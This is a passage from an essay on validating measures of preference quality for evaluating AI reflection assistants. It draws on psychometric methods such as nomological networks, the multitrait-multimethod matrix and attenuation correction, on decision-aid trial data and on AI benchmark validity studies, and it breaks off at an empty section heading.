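| Choosing the same option three weeks later, if nothing relevant has changed | Positive | The reasons are still there |
| Confidence in the choice | Weakly positive | People can also be sure of a poor preference |
| A tight deadline or a pushy recruiter | Negative | Pressure cuts deliberation short |
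| Regret six months later | Weakly negative | Luck affects regret too |
| Size of vocabulary | About zero | Articulate people don't want better things |
| Which of two reasonable jobs the person chose | About zero | Otherwise the measure favours one of the jobs |

The predictions of zero are as important as the others. If people who chose the transport authority scored higher than people who chose the consultancy in every sample, the researcher should suspect that the measure gives higher scores to people who want to be home by six. Researchers can test an index the same way, as long as none of its components appears in the table.

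The table won't persuade everyone. A hedonist would add experienced wellbeing with a strong positive correlation, and might drop the quiz. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and one who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. They conclude that public validation is impossible unless the people who use a construct accept substantially the same network.

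A failed prediction may not show what went wrong. Suppose researchers expect a new scale of preference quality to correlate with regret, but the correlation is only 0.02. The scale may not measure preference quality, the theory may be wrong because regret depends almost entirely on luck, or the study may be faulty because the researchers asked about regret after only two days. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to blame the theory and revise it, but require new data to test the revised version. Without that rule, researchers could explain away every failure and keep the scale.

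A measure can become better than the standard it was first checked against, as the thermometer did. People began with the poor standard of how hot objects felt, and found that a column of mercury expanded roughly in step with the feeling. But the mercury was more consistent than touch, and it gave nearly the same melting point each time for the same material. A theory of moving particles eventually explained why. Similarly, psychologists first valued intelligence tests because the scores agreed with teachers' opinions, and later trusted the tests over the teachers. A researcher could start in the same way with preference quality, perhaps by asking close friends whether Ruth wants the right job. However, thermometers let people find regularities they could not have found by touch, such as stable melting points, and so far nobody has found an equivalent for preferences.

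A network of predictions may also fit more than one construct. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, discusses Borsboom's objection that few theoretical terms in psychology can be identified by their relations to other things. The objection applies to the table above. Conscientious people probably do well on quizzes, give consistent answers, avoid last-minute decisions and have fewer regrets, so a scale of conscientiousness might pass most of the rows. To distinguish conscientiousness from good preferences, a researcher would need a prediction on which they differ. For example, Ruth's conscientiousness should be about the same whatever she is deciding, but her preference between the jobs could be good and her preference between two pensions poor.

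Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that many researchers use the term construct validity, but few follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendation to quantify it with a network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Two attributes, two methods

A correlation can also be misleading when both scores were collected in the same way, a problem psychologists call shared method variance. In 1920 Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality, which seemed far too high. The raters had presumably formed a general impression of each teacher and let it affect every rating. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to detect this. The researcher measures at least two attributes, each by at least two methods, and puts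 all the correlations in one table.

In an invented example, two hundred people who each have two job offers talk them over with a reflection assistant. They then fill in a questionnaire about how good their preference is and how confident they are in it. Independent coders who haven't seen the questionnaires read the transcripts and rate the same two things. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations.

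| Invented matrix that passes | Quality, self-report | Confidence, self-report | Quality, coders | Confidence, coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, self-report | (0.80) | | | |
| Confidence, self-report | 0.30 | (0.85) | | |
| Quality, coders | 0.50 | 0.12 | (0.70) | |
| Confidence, coders | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.25 | (0.75) |

Campbell and Fiske begin with the correlations between different methods of measuring the same attribute. These are 0.50 for quality and 0.55 for confidence, both well above zero, so people who score high on an attribute by one method tend to score high on it by another. This agreement is called convergent validity.

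The next step is to compare them with the correlations between measures that differ in both attribute and method, which are 0.12 and 0.15. Self-reported quality should agree more with the coders' judgments of quality than with their judgments of confidence, and it does. Campbell and Fiske admit that this requirement looks too obvious to state, but they found that published tests often failed it.

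A harder requirement is that the same attribute measured in different ways should correlate more than different attributes measured in the same way. Self-reported quality and self-reported confidence correlate at 0.30, and the coders' two ratings correlate at 0.25. Both figures are below 0.50, so the matrix meets this requirement. The shared questionnaire still raises the correlation somewhat, since self-reported quality correlates at 0.30 with self-reported confidence but at only 0.15 with the coders' ratings of confidence.

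Finally, the attributes should relate to one another in the same way whichever method the researcher uses. Testing this properly requires a third attribute, such as knowledge. The researcher could then check whether quality correlates more strongly with knowledge than with confidence, both on the questionnaires and in the coders' ratings.

Now suppose the same study had produced these numbers.

| Invented matrix that fails | Quality, self-report | Confidence, self-report | Quality, coders | Confidence, coders |
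|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, self-report | (0.80) | | | |
| Confidence, self-report | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Quality, coders | 0.15 | 0.20 | (0.70) | |
| Confidence, coders | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 | (0.75) |

Self-reported quality correlates only 0.15 with the coders' ratings of quality but 0.35 with their ratings of confidence. People who say they have a good preference tend to be those who sound sure of themselves. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would have seen a reliable quality score that correlated 0.70 with self-reported confidence, and might have reported that good preferences make people confident.

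The matrix doesn't show whose ratings of quality are at fault. The coders may be no better than the questionnaire, since their ratings of quality and confidence correlate at 0.60. The two methods also aren't fully independent, because a person who feels sure will tick "sure" on the questionnaire and sound sure when talking to the assistant. Campbell and Fiske regard independence as a matter of degree and want methods that differ as much as possible. Ratings from a friend who never saw the transcript would be a better second method than the coders.

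Real matrices from the period often looked like the failing one. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. When officers and their subordinates both rated the officers' leadership, only one of 11 aspects of leadership met even the second requirement. The best example Campbell and Fiske found was an assessment of 124 clinical psychologists, in which self-ratings and teammates' ratings of the most successful traits correlated at 0.31 to 0.46. Even there, self-ratings of assertiveness correlated slightly better with teammates' ratings of talkativeness than with teammates' ratings of assertiveness. Preference quality is harder to see than talkativeness, so a correlation of 0.50 between two very different measures of it would be surprisingly good.

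### Correcting for noise

Campbell and Fiske warn that researchers should judge each correlation in the light of the reliability of both measures. The attenuation formula shows how much unreliable measures weaken a correlation:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If congruence and stability truly correlate at 0.60, and their measures have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.50, the observed correlation would be about 0.38 (0.60 × √(0.80 × 0.50)). One measure would then appear to account for about 14% of the variation in the other, when the true figure is 36%.

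Dividing by the square root reverses the calculation. In the passing matrix, the correlation between the two measures of quality rises from 0.50 to about 0.67. In the failing matrix, it rises only from 0.15 to 0.20, so noise can't explain the failure.

The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates. If the researcher believed the weaker measure had a reliability of 0.30 instead of 0.50, the correction would raise the observed correlation from 0.38 to 0.78, and a modest relationship would look strong. This is a practical obstacle to measuring preference quality, because Trenaman and colleagues found that decision aid trials seldom report the reliability of their congruence measures.

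The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent, and they often aren't when the measures share a method. A participant in a good mood may rate both quality and confidence higher, which inflates the correlation between them. Correcting the 0.70 in the failing matrix to 0.85 would inflate it further.

*The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method* describes reliability as people keeping the same rank order from one occasion to the next, so a measure can be reliable even if nobody gives the same answer twice. If everyone's rating of evenings at home rose by one point over the winter, for example, the measure could still be perfectly reliable.

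### Validating a use of a score

In 1989, the educational psychologist Samuel Messick brought the different kinds of validity evidence together under construct validity and treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. As Freiesleben describes this view, these conclusions depend on background assumptions, related evidence and the ethical consequences of using the score. Suppose a health service paid clinics for low scores on the Decisional Conflict Scale. Staff might learn to talk patients out of reasonable doubts, and Messick would count that against using the scale this way, even if the scale had worked well in trials.

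Michael Kane turned this into a procedure called argument-based validation. The evaluator writes out the claims that lead from the answers to the final use, then looks for evidence for each. For Ruth, the first claims might be that her answers were scored correctly, that the score reflects how good her preference is, and that slightly different questions would have given a similar score. The next might be that the score rose because of the assistant and not because she spent forty minutes thinking, and the last that a university careers service should therefore buy the assistant. Each claim needs its own evidence, and one bad step is enough to make the argument fail. A score could be good enough for deciding which students an adviser should ring back but not for advertising that the assistant improves preferences.

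Borsboom and others object that Kane's approach makes validity so broad that nobody can tell where it is established. Freiesleben adds that the approach does little to define the construct, and notes that Kane accepts that abstract constructs usually need a nomological network. Kane's procedure is useful for finding a missing step, but the step from score to preference quality still has the least evidence.

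### Groups, payoffs and simulated shoppers

Researchers can sometimes choose or design cases where they know something about the right answer, and test the measure on those. The oldest way to do this is to compare groups that ought to differ. When Louis Thurstone and Ernest Chave developed a scale of attitudes to the church, they checked that church members and people who didn't go to church had different scores. If the two groups had scored the same, that would have been serious evidence against the scale.

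For preference quality, a researcher might compare people who had an hour to accept a job with people who had a fortnight. Or they might compare people who had taken part in a deliberative poll, a structured public discussion with balanced briefings, with people who hadn't. But it is hard to know beforehand which group has the better preferences. The churchgoers had chosen to go to church, whereas having a fortnight to decide shows only that someone had time. The groups also differ in other ways, since employers may give more time to senior candidates, who also know more about the work.

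A perfect match between scores and groups would be suspicious too. Cronbach and Meehl expect the scores of churchgoers and non-churchgoers to overlap on a scale of attitude toward church, because some people stay away from church and still like it. They would distrust an intelligence item that correlated at 0.95 with age among primary school children, since it would measure little besides age. Likewise, a scale that perfectly separated rushed from unrushed candidates would be measuring only the deadline.

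Cronbach and Meehl also describe experiments in which researchers change something in people and see whether the test detects it. They mention the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's distinction between two effects of coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as their score, the test responded to a real improvement, but if only the score rises, the test has poor validity. A reflection assistant could also raise only the score, for example by teaching Ruth to use words like "trade-off" that impress coders. To tell this apart from real improvement, we would need an equivalent of schoolwork for preferences, which we don't have.

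Experimental economists can create a right answer by assigning participants a payoff function, a rule that sets how much money each option earns them. This is called inducing values. For example, a participant receives a card that pays 20p for each evening a month at home and £1 for every £10,000 of salary. A job like the consultancy, with 20 evenings at home and a salary of £60,000, earns £4 plus £6, which is £10. A job like the one at the transport authority, with 30 evenings and £45,000, earns £6 plus £4.50, which is £10.50, so it is the right choice by 50p. If the experimenter makes the rule hard to apply, perhaps with many features or a long description, some participants will choose badly, and the experimenter can check whether their scores for congruence or reasoning are lower.

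This is the closest thing to ground truth, but it tests whether people can apply a preference, while a reflection assistant is supposed to help them form one. Participants don't have to work out whether evenings matter more than salary, because that is written on the card. They also bring their own tastes, so someone who hates travelling may pick the transport job without looking at the card and get the right answer by accident. A measure that failed this test would be hard to trust, since it couldn't detect a poor choice even when the person's goals were fully known, but passing wouldn't show that it works for Ruth.

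Simulated users offer another way to get a right answer to check against. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, built CoShop, a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) in which an AI agent helps a simulated shopper find clothes, films or books. Each shopper's target is the last item that a real customer bought or rated at least four out of five. The target's features are the shopper's full preferences, but at first the shopper is aware of only a few, around 4 of 37 on average for clothes. The agent can make the shopper aware of more, but the method that works depends on the feature. A question is enough for price, but the shopper may need to see examples to form a view on sequins, and may need an explanation to form one on types of fabric. After at most five turns, the agent recommends five items, and a language model playing the shopper picks one using only the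 preferences the shopper is aware of by then.

With the simulated shoppers, researchers can use known right answers to score what share of the preferences a shopper became aware of and whether the shopper picked the target. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when told every preference at the start, but 27.6% of the time in conversation with the shoppers. None of the five models, all since overtaken by newer ones, exceeded 56% in any of the three areas, and they typically didn't offer the explanations that some preferences required.

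The two scores also ranked the models differently. On clothes, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini made shoppers aware of 54% of their preferences, and they picked the target 42% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made them aware of only 46%, but they picked the target 56% of the time. GPT-5.2 ended its conversations sooner and searched far more of the catalogue, which probably made up for knowing less about the shopper. So two sound measures can disagree about which assistant is better, even when it is clear what the shopper wants, because one of them also reflects how well the assistant searches.

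CoShop's shoppers are much simpler than Ruth. They form each preference in a single step and never revise it, as Saracay and colleagues acknowledge, so a conversation like hers, in which pay came to matter less, couldn't happen. The software that interprets the agent's messages identified what the agent's questions were about correctly only 74% of the time. Saracay and colleagues checked their model of shoppers with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. Every participant needed an example or explanation for at least one of ten features, and in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples, they then stated a preference, though not necessarily a good one.

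The larger problem is that CoShop treats whatever a customer bought as what they wanted. If the customer bought a jumper and never wore it, an agent that steered the simulated shopper to something better would be marked wrong. A researcher could give the simulated shoppers a preference-quality questionnaire and see whether their scores rise as they become aware of more features. That would test whether the questionnaire detects missing preferences, but not whether it detects bad ones, and the researcher couldn't check whether a simulated shopper later regretted a purchase.

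### Putting a price on a clean lake

Economists face a similar problem when they value things that nobody sells, because there is no price to check their estimates against. In contingent valuation, the best-known method, a survey might ask households how much extra tax they would pay to keep a local lake clean. The USDA Forest Service's *Reliability and Validity of Nonmarket Valuation Approaches* explains that markets give at best a rough idea of how much people value public goods such as views and the survival of species.

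Mullarkey (1999), in *Lessons Learned*, assesses such surveys by content, construct and criterion validity. A survey has content validity if it describes the lake and the payment properly. It has construct validity if the answers behave as theory predicts, for instance if richer households offer more. It has criterion validity if the answers match something closer to the truth, such as what people pay when a researcher can arrange a real sale. Mullarkey also applies the lessons from these surveys to conjoint analysis, in which people judge packages with different features and prices. Bishop and Boyle (2019), in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, distinguish reliability, which concerns variance, from validity, which concerns bias. If households would really pay £25 and repeated surveys always give about £40, the survey is reliable but biased.

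The best-known check on construct validity is the scope test, which checks whether people place a higher value on a larger amount of a good. A survey might ask one group what they would pay to clean one lake and another group what they would pay to clean ten. If both groups offer £30, the survey is probably measuring something other than the value of the lakes, such as the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. The test doesn't require a right answer because it checks only the direction of the difference. It is also weak, since theory doesn't predict how much more ten lakes should be worth, and a survey that gave £30 and £31 might pass.

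Researchers can test preference measures in an equivalent way. Suppose the transport authority adds a week's holiday to its offer and changes nothing else. Ruth has no reason to like the job less, so if she does, a measure of preference quality should give her a lower score. A researcher could run this test on hundreds of people without any view about which job is better for them.

Decades of such tests haven't ended the argument, so the precedent isn't entirely encouraging. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic report in *Valuing Environmental Resources* that some critics doubted any contingent valuation study could meet the standard criteria of reliability and validity, and that Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch thought the answers expressed moral sentiments, not economic values. Gregory and colleagues accept the aim of putting a monetary value on environmental damage, but think it's unrealistic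 to expect people to come up with a single overall figure. The same criticism applies to a questionnaire that asks Ruth how good her preference is. She can say whether she knows the salary, but she may have no way to work out an overall score.

### The same standards for AI

Researchers who test AI systems have recently begun asking for the same kinds of evidence, because there are no agreed right answers for the concepts they want to measure, such as reasoning or bias. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend defining a concept before designing an instrument to measure it, so that people without technical expertise can debate the definition. With a reflection assistant, job-seekers and patients could say what they think a better preference is before a developer writes the questionnaire. Wallach and colleagues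 also stress that a measure validated in one context may not be valid in another.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences and produced a checklist for benchmark developers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) still finds that construct validity has had limited attention in AI evaluation. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a version of Campbell and Fiske's matrix in which the methods are different ways of asking a language model the same question, such as paraphrasing or translating it.

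*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparing a new benchmark with old ones isn't enough to validate it. It describes a hypothetical benchmark, IntelliBench, whose developers claim it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. If those other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the agreement is evidence against IntelliBench, and all of them may be measuring model size and the amount of training data. Likewise, if the Decisional Conflict Scale doesn't measure preference quality, a new scale's agreement with it is evidence against the new scale.

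Freiesleben recommends drawing up a nomological network before writing any test questions. He thinks networks may suit AI models better than people, because a researcher can run one model through hundreds of tests, while human participants get tired and leave. Studies of preference quality don't have that advantage, even when they evaluate an AI system, because preference quality is an attribute of people.

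In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used such a test to check whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept rank models in the same way. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight benchmarks that were unsuitable. Sharing a score format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all the others, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement. The failing matrix has the same pattern, with questionnaires instead of graders.

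Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, seems to measure the wrong thing. It uses questions like this one: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. Desai and colleagues note that this accuracy score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a new model.

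Benchmarks for some safety concepts, including bias and the refusal of harmful requests, often agreed poorly with others that had the same label. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, since a concept such as bias may have several parts that needn't correlate, like the parts of an index. They can't tell whether the benchmarks measure poorly or their developers disagree about the concept, because the developers often haven't said precisely what they mean by it.

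## Do the existing measures agree with one another?

Trials of decision aids could show whether measures of preference quality agree, since most collect several measures from the same patients, but researchers seldom report the comparison. Trenaman and colleagues reviewed 273 measures from 49 trials and found little evidence of reliability and even less of validity. Of the 109 measures of decision process, knowledge or congruence, 6% had any evidence of validity, down from 16% in an earlier review of 86 trials. Only one of the 12 congruence measures had any. The 6% is generous, because a trial could qualify by citing an earlier paper that had validated the questionnaire. Trenaman and colleagues didn't follow up those citations, however, so some measures may have better evidence elsewhere. Anyone evaluating a reflection assistant needs a measure whose scores move when something changes that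 matters to patients or clinicians, and researchers reported this for only one of the 109.

Most published correlations come from studies of a single questionnaire or a single treatment. Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a decision regret scale*, gave the five regret statements to four groups of patients facing different decisions. Hou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Decision regret related to urinary diversion choices after cystectomy*, questioned 112 people in China after surgery to remove the bladder and reroute their urine. Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring decision quality*, tested the breast cancer version of the Decision Quality Instruments on 440 women who had had surgery.

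Psychologists have compared many more measures of risk preference, a person's appetite for risk. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, 2017) tested 1,507 adults with 39 measures. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, 2025) pooled correlations from 28 long-running surveys.

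The table gives the main results. In the medical rows, high scores are bad for regret and conflict and good for everything else. One yardstick is the rule of thumb, repeated in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, that measures of the same construct should correlate at 0.5 or more.

| Measures compared | Study | Design and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and satisfaction with the decision | Brehaut and colleagues | Questionnaires, four patient groups | −0.40 to −0.60 |
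| Regret and decisional conflict | Brehaut and colleagues | Same | 0.31 to 0.52 |
| Regret and quality of life | Brehaut and colleagues | Same | −0.25 to −0.27 |
| Regret and decisional conflict | Hou and colleagues | One questionnaire after surgery, 112 patients | 0.71 |
| Regret and quality of life | Hou and colleagues | Same | −0.59 |
| Decisional conflict and quality of life | Hou and colleagues | Same | −0.50 |
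| Congruence and confidence | Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues | Postal survey about 2½ years after the decision, 440 women | 9.12 out of 10 if treatment matched goals, 9.07 if not |
| Congruence and regret | Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues | Same | 91% would choose the same surgery again if it matched, 85% if not |
| Self-rated risk-taking and behavioural tasks | Frey and colleagues | One day of testing, 1,507 adults | 0.06 on average |
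| Self-ratings of risk-taking with one another | Frey and colleagues | Same | 0.20 on average |
| Behavioural tasks with one another | Frey and colleagues | Same | 0.08 on average |
| Self-ratings of risk-taking with one another | Bagaïni and colleagues | 49 samples from 28 surveys | 0.41 on average |
| All measures of risk preference | Bagaïni and colleagues | Same | 0.17 on average |

### Questionnaires that agree

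Brehaut and colleagues describe all three of their links with regret as strong. That is fair for satisfaction but overstates the link with quality of life, which accounts for only 6% or 7% of the variation in regret. A weak link is reasonable, because a patient can be glad of the treatment she chose and still have a miserable year with the illness. Answers to the five regret statements are highly consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.81 to 0.92.

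Hou and colleagues found much closer links. In their sample, decisional conflict accounts for half of the variation in regret, and correcting for noise in the two scales would raise the share further. However, the patients answered every question on one form after the operation, so their conflict scores record how they looked back on the decision, which may differ from how much they struggled while making it. Only 45.5% had made the choice themselves, and for most of the others, the doctor had made it. A man whose doctor chose his operation may respond to "I feel I have made an informed choice" based on little more than whether he is content with the result.

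The two scales also overlap in wording, since both have people rate whether they are content with the decision and would stick with it. If Ruth likes her new job, she will probably answer favorably on both scales, however she chose it.

*Development and psychometric properties of a brief measure of subjective decision quality* (2014) shows that even questions about quite different things can behave this way.

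In the 2014 paper's survey, 320 women who had learned within the past 18 months that they had breast cancer rated their regret, their satisfaction and whether the treatment was right for them. They also rated whether they had had enough information, time and involvement. A factor analysis put all six ratings into a single group, with an alpha of 0.77 to 0.85, even though how much time a woman had is a separate matter from how she feels about the result. The paper also cites earlier research in which how informed patients felt was only weakly related to what they knew. So each woman's general impression of her treatment probably influenced all her ratings, as happened with Thorndike's teachers. Between 70% and 89% of the women gave the most favourable answer to each question, so the agreement depends on the minority who had a complaint.

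Asking the questions at different times removes some of this overlap. In *Exploring the Mediating Role of Decisional Conflict*, Stuit, Engelsbel and colleagues (2025) had Dutch mental health patients fill in the Decisional Conflict Scale at the start of treatment, then measured their symptoms and satisfaction three to six months later. Patients' ratings of how informed, supported and clear about their values they felt were all associated with the severity of their later symptoms. Stuit and colleagues then used the scale's items on uncertainty and the quality of the decision to test whether decisional conflict explained these links. It explained only the link between feeling informed and symptoms, and none of the links with satisfaction. This pattern is much weaker than the one in the bladder cancer study, but only 58 patients completed both rounds, and the researchers had calculated that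 they needed 118. Patients with milder symptoms may also find it easier to feel informed.

### Why congruence stands apart

Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues expected women whose surgery matched their goals to be more confident and have less regret. The women had either a mastectomy, which removes the breast, or a lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and is usually combined with radiation. Of the women, 89% had the operation that a regression model predicted from their goals. But these matched women were hardly more confident than the others, and the share who would choose the same surgery again differed by six percentage points between the two groups, which could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

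One explanation is that regret and confidence have shared method variance, while congruence is measured quite differently. A woman judges her own decision when she reports regret and confidence, so a wish to think well of it will improve both scores. For congruence, she rates only goals such as keeping her breast or avoiding radiation, not whether the treatment suited her, so that wish may not change the model's prediction at all. A shared mood would therefore not be enough to explain a correlation between congruence and the self-reports.

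The congruence score partly reflects the preferences women reported. The model's average predicted chance of having a mastectomy was 70% for women who said they had preferred one, 30% for those who had been unsure and 8% for those who had preferred a lumpectomy. Still, the score probably misclassifies some women. A woman whose choice was unusual for someone with her ratings may have had a good reason that the questionnaire left out, such as her husband's wishes. The score may also wrongly count some women as matched, because they rated their goals about two and a half years after the decision. A woman who lost a breast reluctantly may since have come to care less about keeping it.

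Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, where nearly everyone scores close to the top and there is little room for differences. Average confidence was above 9 out of 10 in both groups. The 89% figure creates a similar problem, because it leaves fewer than 50 mismatched women. Only about seven of them didn't want the same surgery again, and the gap would have closed if three of the seven had answered differently.

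A rough calculation shows how strong a link could go unnoticed in these conditions. Suppose that fit and regret both follow a bell curve among women, and that researchers can see only who falls in the worst 11% for fit and the worst 10% for regret. If the true correlation were 0.3, about 21% of the mismatched women and 8% of the matched women would not want the same surgery again. That would be about ten mismatched women, and a study this size can't reliably distinguish ten from the seven it found. If the true correlation were 0.5, the figures would be 31% and 7%, or about 15 mismatched women, which would be hard to miss. So, unless the model misclassified many women, there may be a modest link between congruence and regret, but probably not one that meets the rule of thumb.

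### What moves together across trials

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), the latest Cochrane review of decision aids, covers 209 trials that compared aids with usual care. On average, patients who used an aid made choices that fitted their informed values better, although the evidence for this is less certain than for the other outcomes. They also knew more, judged risks more accurately, felt better informed and were clearer about their values, and fewer of them left the decision to the clinician. Their regret did not differ from that of patients who received usual care.

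This pattern is an agreement between average scores on congruence, knowledge and several of the self-reports. Suppose a decision aid teaches the facts to patients who knew little, and helps other patients, who already knew the facts, to choose in line with their values. Average knowledge and average congruence both rise, yet no single patient has improved on both. The averages also come from different sets of trials, since many more trials measured knowledge than congruence or regret. The results show that decision aids affect several measures at once, but not whether people who score high on one measure also score high on another.

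As in the breast cancer study, better congruence didn't bring less regret. If one underlying attribute produced both scores, raising it should have lowered regret at least a little. But regret may have had little room to fall. Hou and colleagues cite a 2016 review of 59 studies of health decisions in which the average regret score was 16.5 out of 100. The Cochrane result is therefore weak evidence against a common cause, and it doesn't support using lower regret as a sign that a decision aid has improved anyone's choices.

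### Two ways of asking how much risk people like

Risk preference is a useful comparison because it is a kind of preference and researchers have measured it in very different ways. Some ask people to describe themselves, for example with the question "Are you generally a risk-taking person or do you try to avoid risks?" Economists tend to prefer behavioural tasks, in which people choose between lotteries or pump up a simulated balloon, often for real money. Other researchers ask how often people do risky things, such as smoking or gambling.

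Frey and colleagues used all three methods on the same adults during a day of testing, and paid them according to their choices in seven of the eight tasks. The self-ratings barely correlated with the tasks, and the tasks barely correlated with one another, so someone who took large risks in the balloon task might choose the safest lottery. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone on each task and averaged the ranks, the result was almost the same as if they had ranked people at random.

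Bagaïni and colleagues found the same gap in the pooled surveys. Self-ratings correlated with one another at 0.41 on average, but correlations between different kinds of measure were around 0.1 or lower. The behavioural tasks are unreliable, averaging 0.25 against 0.61 for the self-ratings, but differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. It mattered much more whether the two measures were of the same kind and covered the same part of life, such as investment or driving.

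The measures may capture different things. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that how often people take a risk depends on opportunity as well as appetite for risk, since people with cars have more chances to drive dangerously. Congruence has the same weakness. A woman can't have a treatment that her surgeon won't offer, and Ruth can't take a job that nobody offers her, so a poor match may reflect a person's options rather than her preferences.

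Frey and colleagues did find a general factor of risk preference, a single score that summarises what many of the measures have in common. It came mainly from the self-ratings, and it also accounted for part of the variation in reported habits like smoking. In a subsample of 109 people, scores on this factor six months apart had a correlation of 0.85, according to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*. This stability could reflect a real and lasting trait. But people also report their own smoking, so part of the agreement may come from people describing themselves consistently.

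Researchers who rely on one method can reach conclusions that another method would not support. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, examined two large datasets and found that people with better working memory and numeracy described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. On average, they found no such relationship in the behavioural tasks. Similarly, researchers who measured preference quality only by questionnaire could find that a reflection assistant improves it, even though a measure such as congruence would show no change.

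### A battery whose parts do agree

Measures of how well people make decisions have a better record. *Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020) defines the term as the ability to make better decisions according to the principles of rational choice models. Psychologists measure it with a battery of short problems. One tests whether people give the same answer when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. Another tests whether they keep putting money into something only because they have already spent a lot on it. Others test whether people's confidence in their knowledge matches their accuracy, and whether they can apply a stated rule for choosing between products.

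In Parker and Fischhoff (2005), *Decision-making Competence*, young people's scores on seven such tasks generally had small, positive correlations. Tasks that are poor measures alone can still add up to a usable total, because their separate errors partly cancel out. If seven tasks correlate at 0.2 on average, the standard formula gives their total a reliability of 7 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.2), or about 0.64. In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) found that the total score of an adult version had good reliability and was related to cognitive ability and socioeconomic status. In the study reported in *Robustness of Adult Decision-Making Competence*, people took the youth version at 19, the adult version at 30, or both, and the results supported the usefulness of the batteries.

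The score also correlates with how people's lives have turned out. *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015) compares the adult scores of 360 people from Pittsburgh with their answers to the Decision Outcome Inventory, the checklist of bad results such as returning a film unwatched. People in the top half for competence were less likely to report 33 of the 41 outcomes. After adjustment for age and socioeconomic status, the outcomes most closely tied to lower competence included eviction, losing a home to the mortgage lender and quitting a job within a week. Owing more than $5,000 on a credit card and getting lost while driving were more common among people with higher competence.

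This agreement is more convincing than agreement between two questionnaires about feelings. The battery tests what people can do and the inventory records what has happened to them, so a good mood can't easily improve both scores. The main doubt is how much of the agreement socioeconomic status explains. Competence correlates at −0.52 with low socioeconomic status, and controlling for status considerably weakens the link between competence and bad outcomes, though it doesn't eliminate it. People with little money may face harder decisions and have less to protect them when things go wrong.

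The battery's problems have standards for a correct or consistent answer, which measures of preference quality lack. The outcomes are also ones that almost everyone wants to avoid, so we can count an eviction as bad without knowing the person's values. But a list of such outcomes wouldn't settle whether Ruth should want the transport job. The battery can show that she reasons well in general, but she might still want the wrong job or reason badly about her two offers.

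### Stability and reasoning quality

There is little evidence on how stability relates to the other families. Brehaut and colleagues found that patients who had changed their decision had much more regret than those who hadn't. The difference (t = 16.11, 175 degrees of freedom) is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.77, higher than any in the table. But the two measures are almost bound to agree, because people often change a decision they are unhappy with, and one of the regret statements is about whether they would make the same choice again. Reversing a decision also differs from giving a different answer when an interviewer repeats a question three weeks later.

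For reasoning quality, the 2015 paper on decision outcomes cites a 2007 study by Parker and others that linked higher competence with less regret. Hou and colleagues also found that the 15 patients who said they understood well how people lived after the other operations had an average regret score of 15, against 30 for the 33 who said they didn't. However, the answers about understanding and regret came from the same questionnaire, and patients may have learned about the other operations only after their own. A test of knowledge before the operation would be better evidence.

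The five families make ten possible pairs, and these studies offer at least some evidence on four of them, which pair regret with congruence, stability, reasoning quality and wellbeing. None of the studies reports a correlation for the other six pairs, such as congruence with stability or knowledge with wellbeing. The evidence on wellbeing comes from quality-of-life questionnaires, not from asking patients how they felt at random moments of the day. No study measured all five families in the same people, so the matrix Campbell and Fiske wanted would be mostly blank. Researchers whose trials already collected knowledge, congruence and regret from the same patients could fill in some of the blanks by publishing the correlations across individual patients alongside the averages, without recruiting anyone new.

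## Can the measures tell better preferences from certainty, contentment or persuasion?

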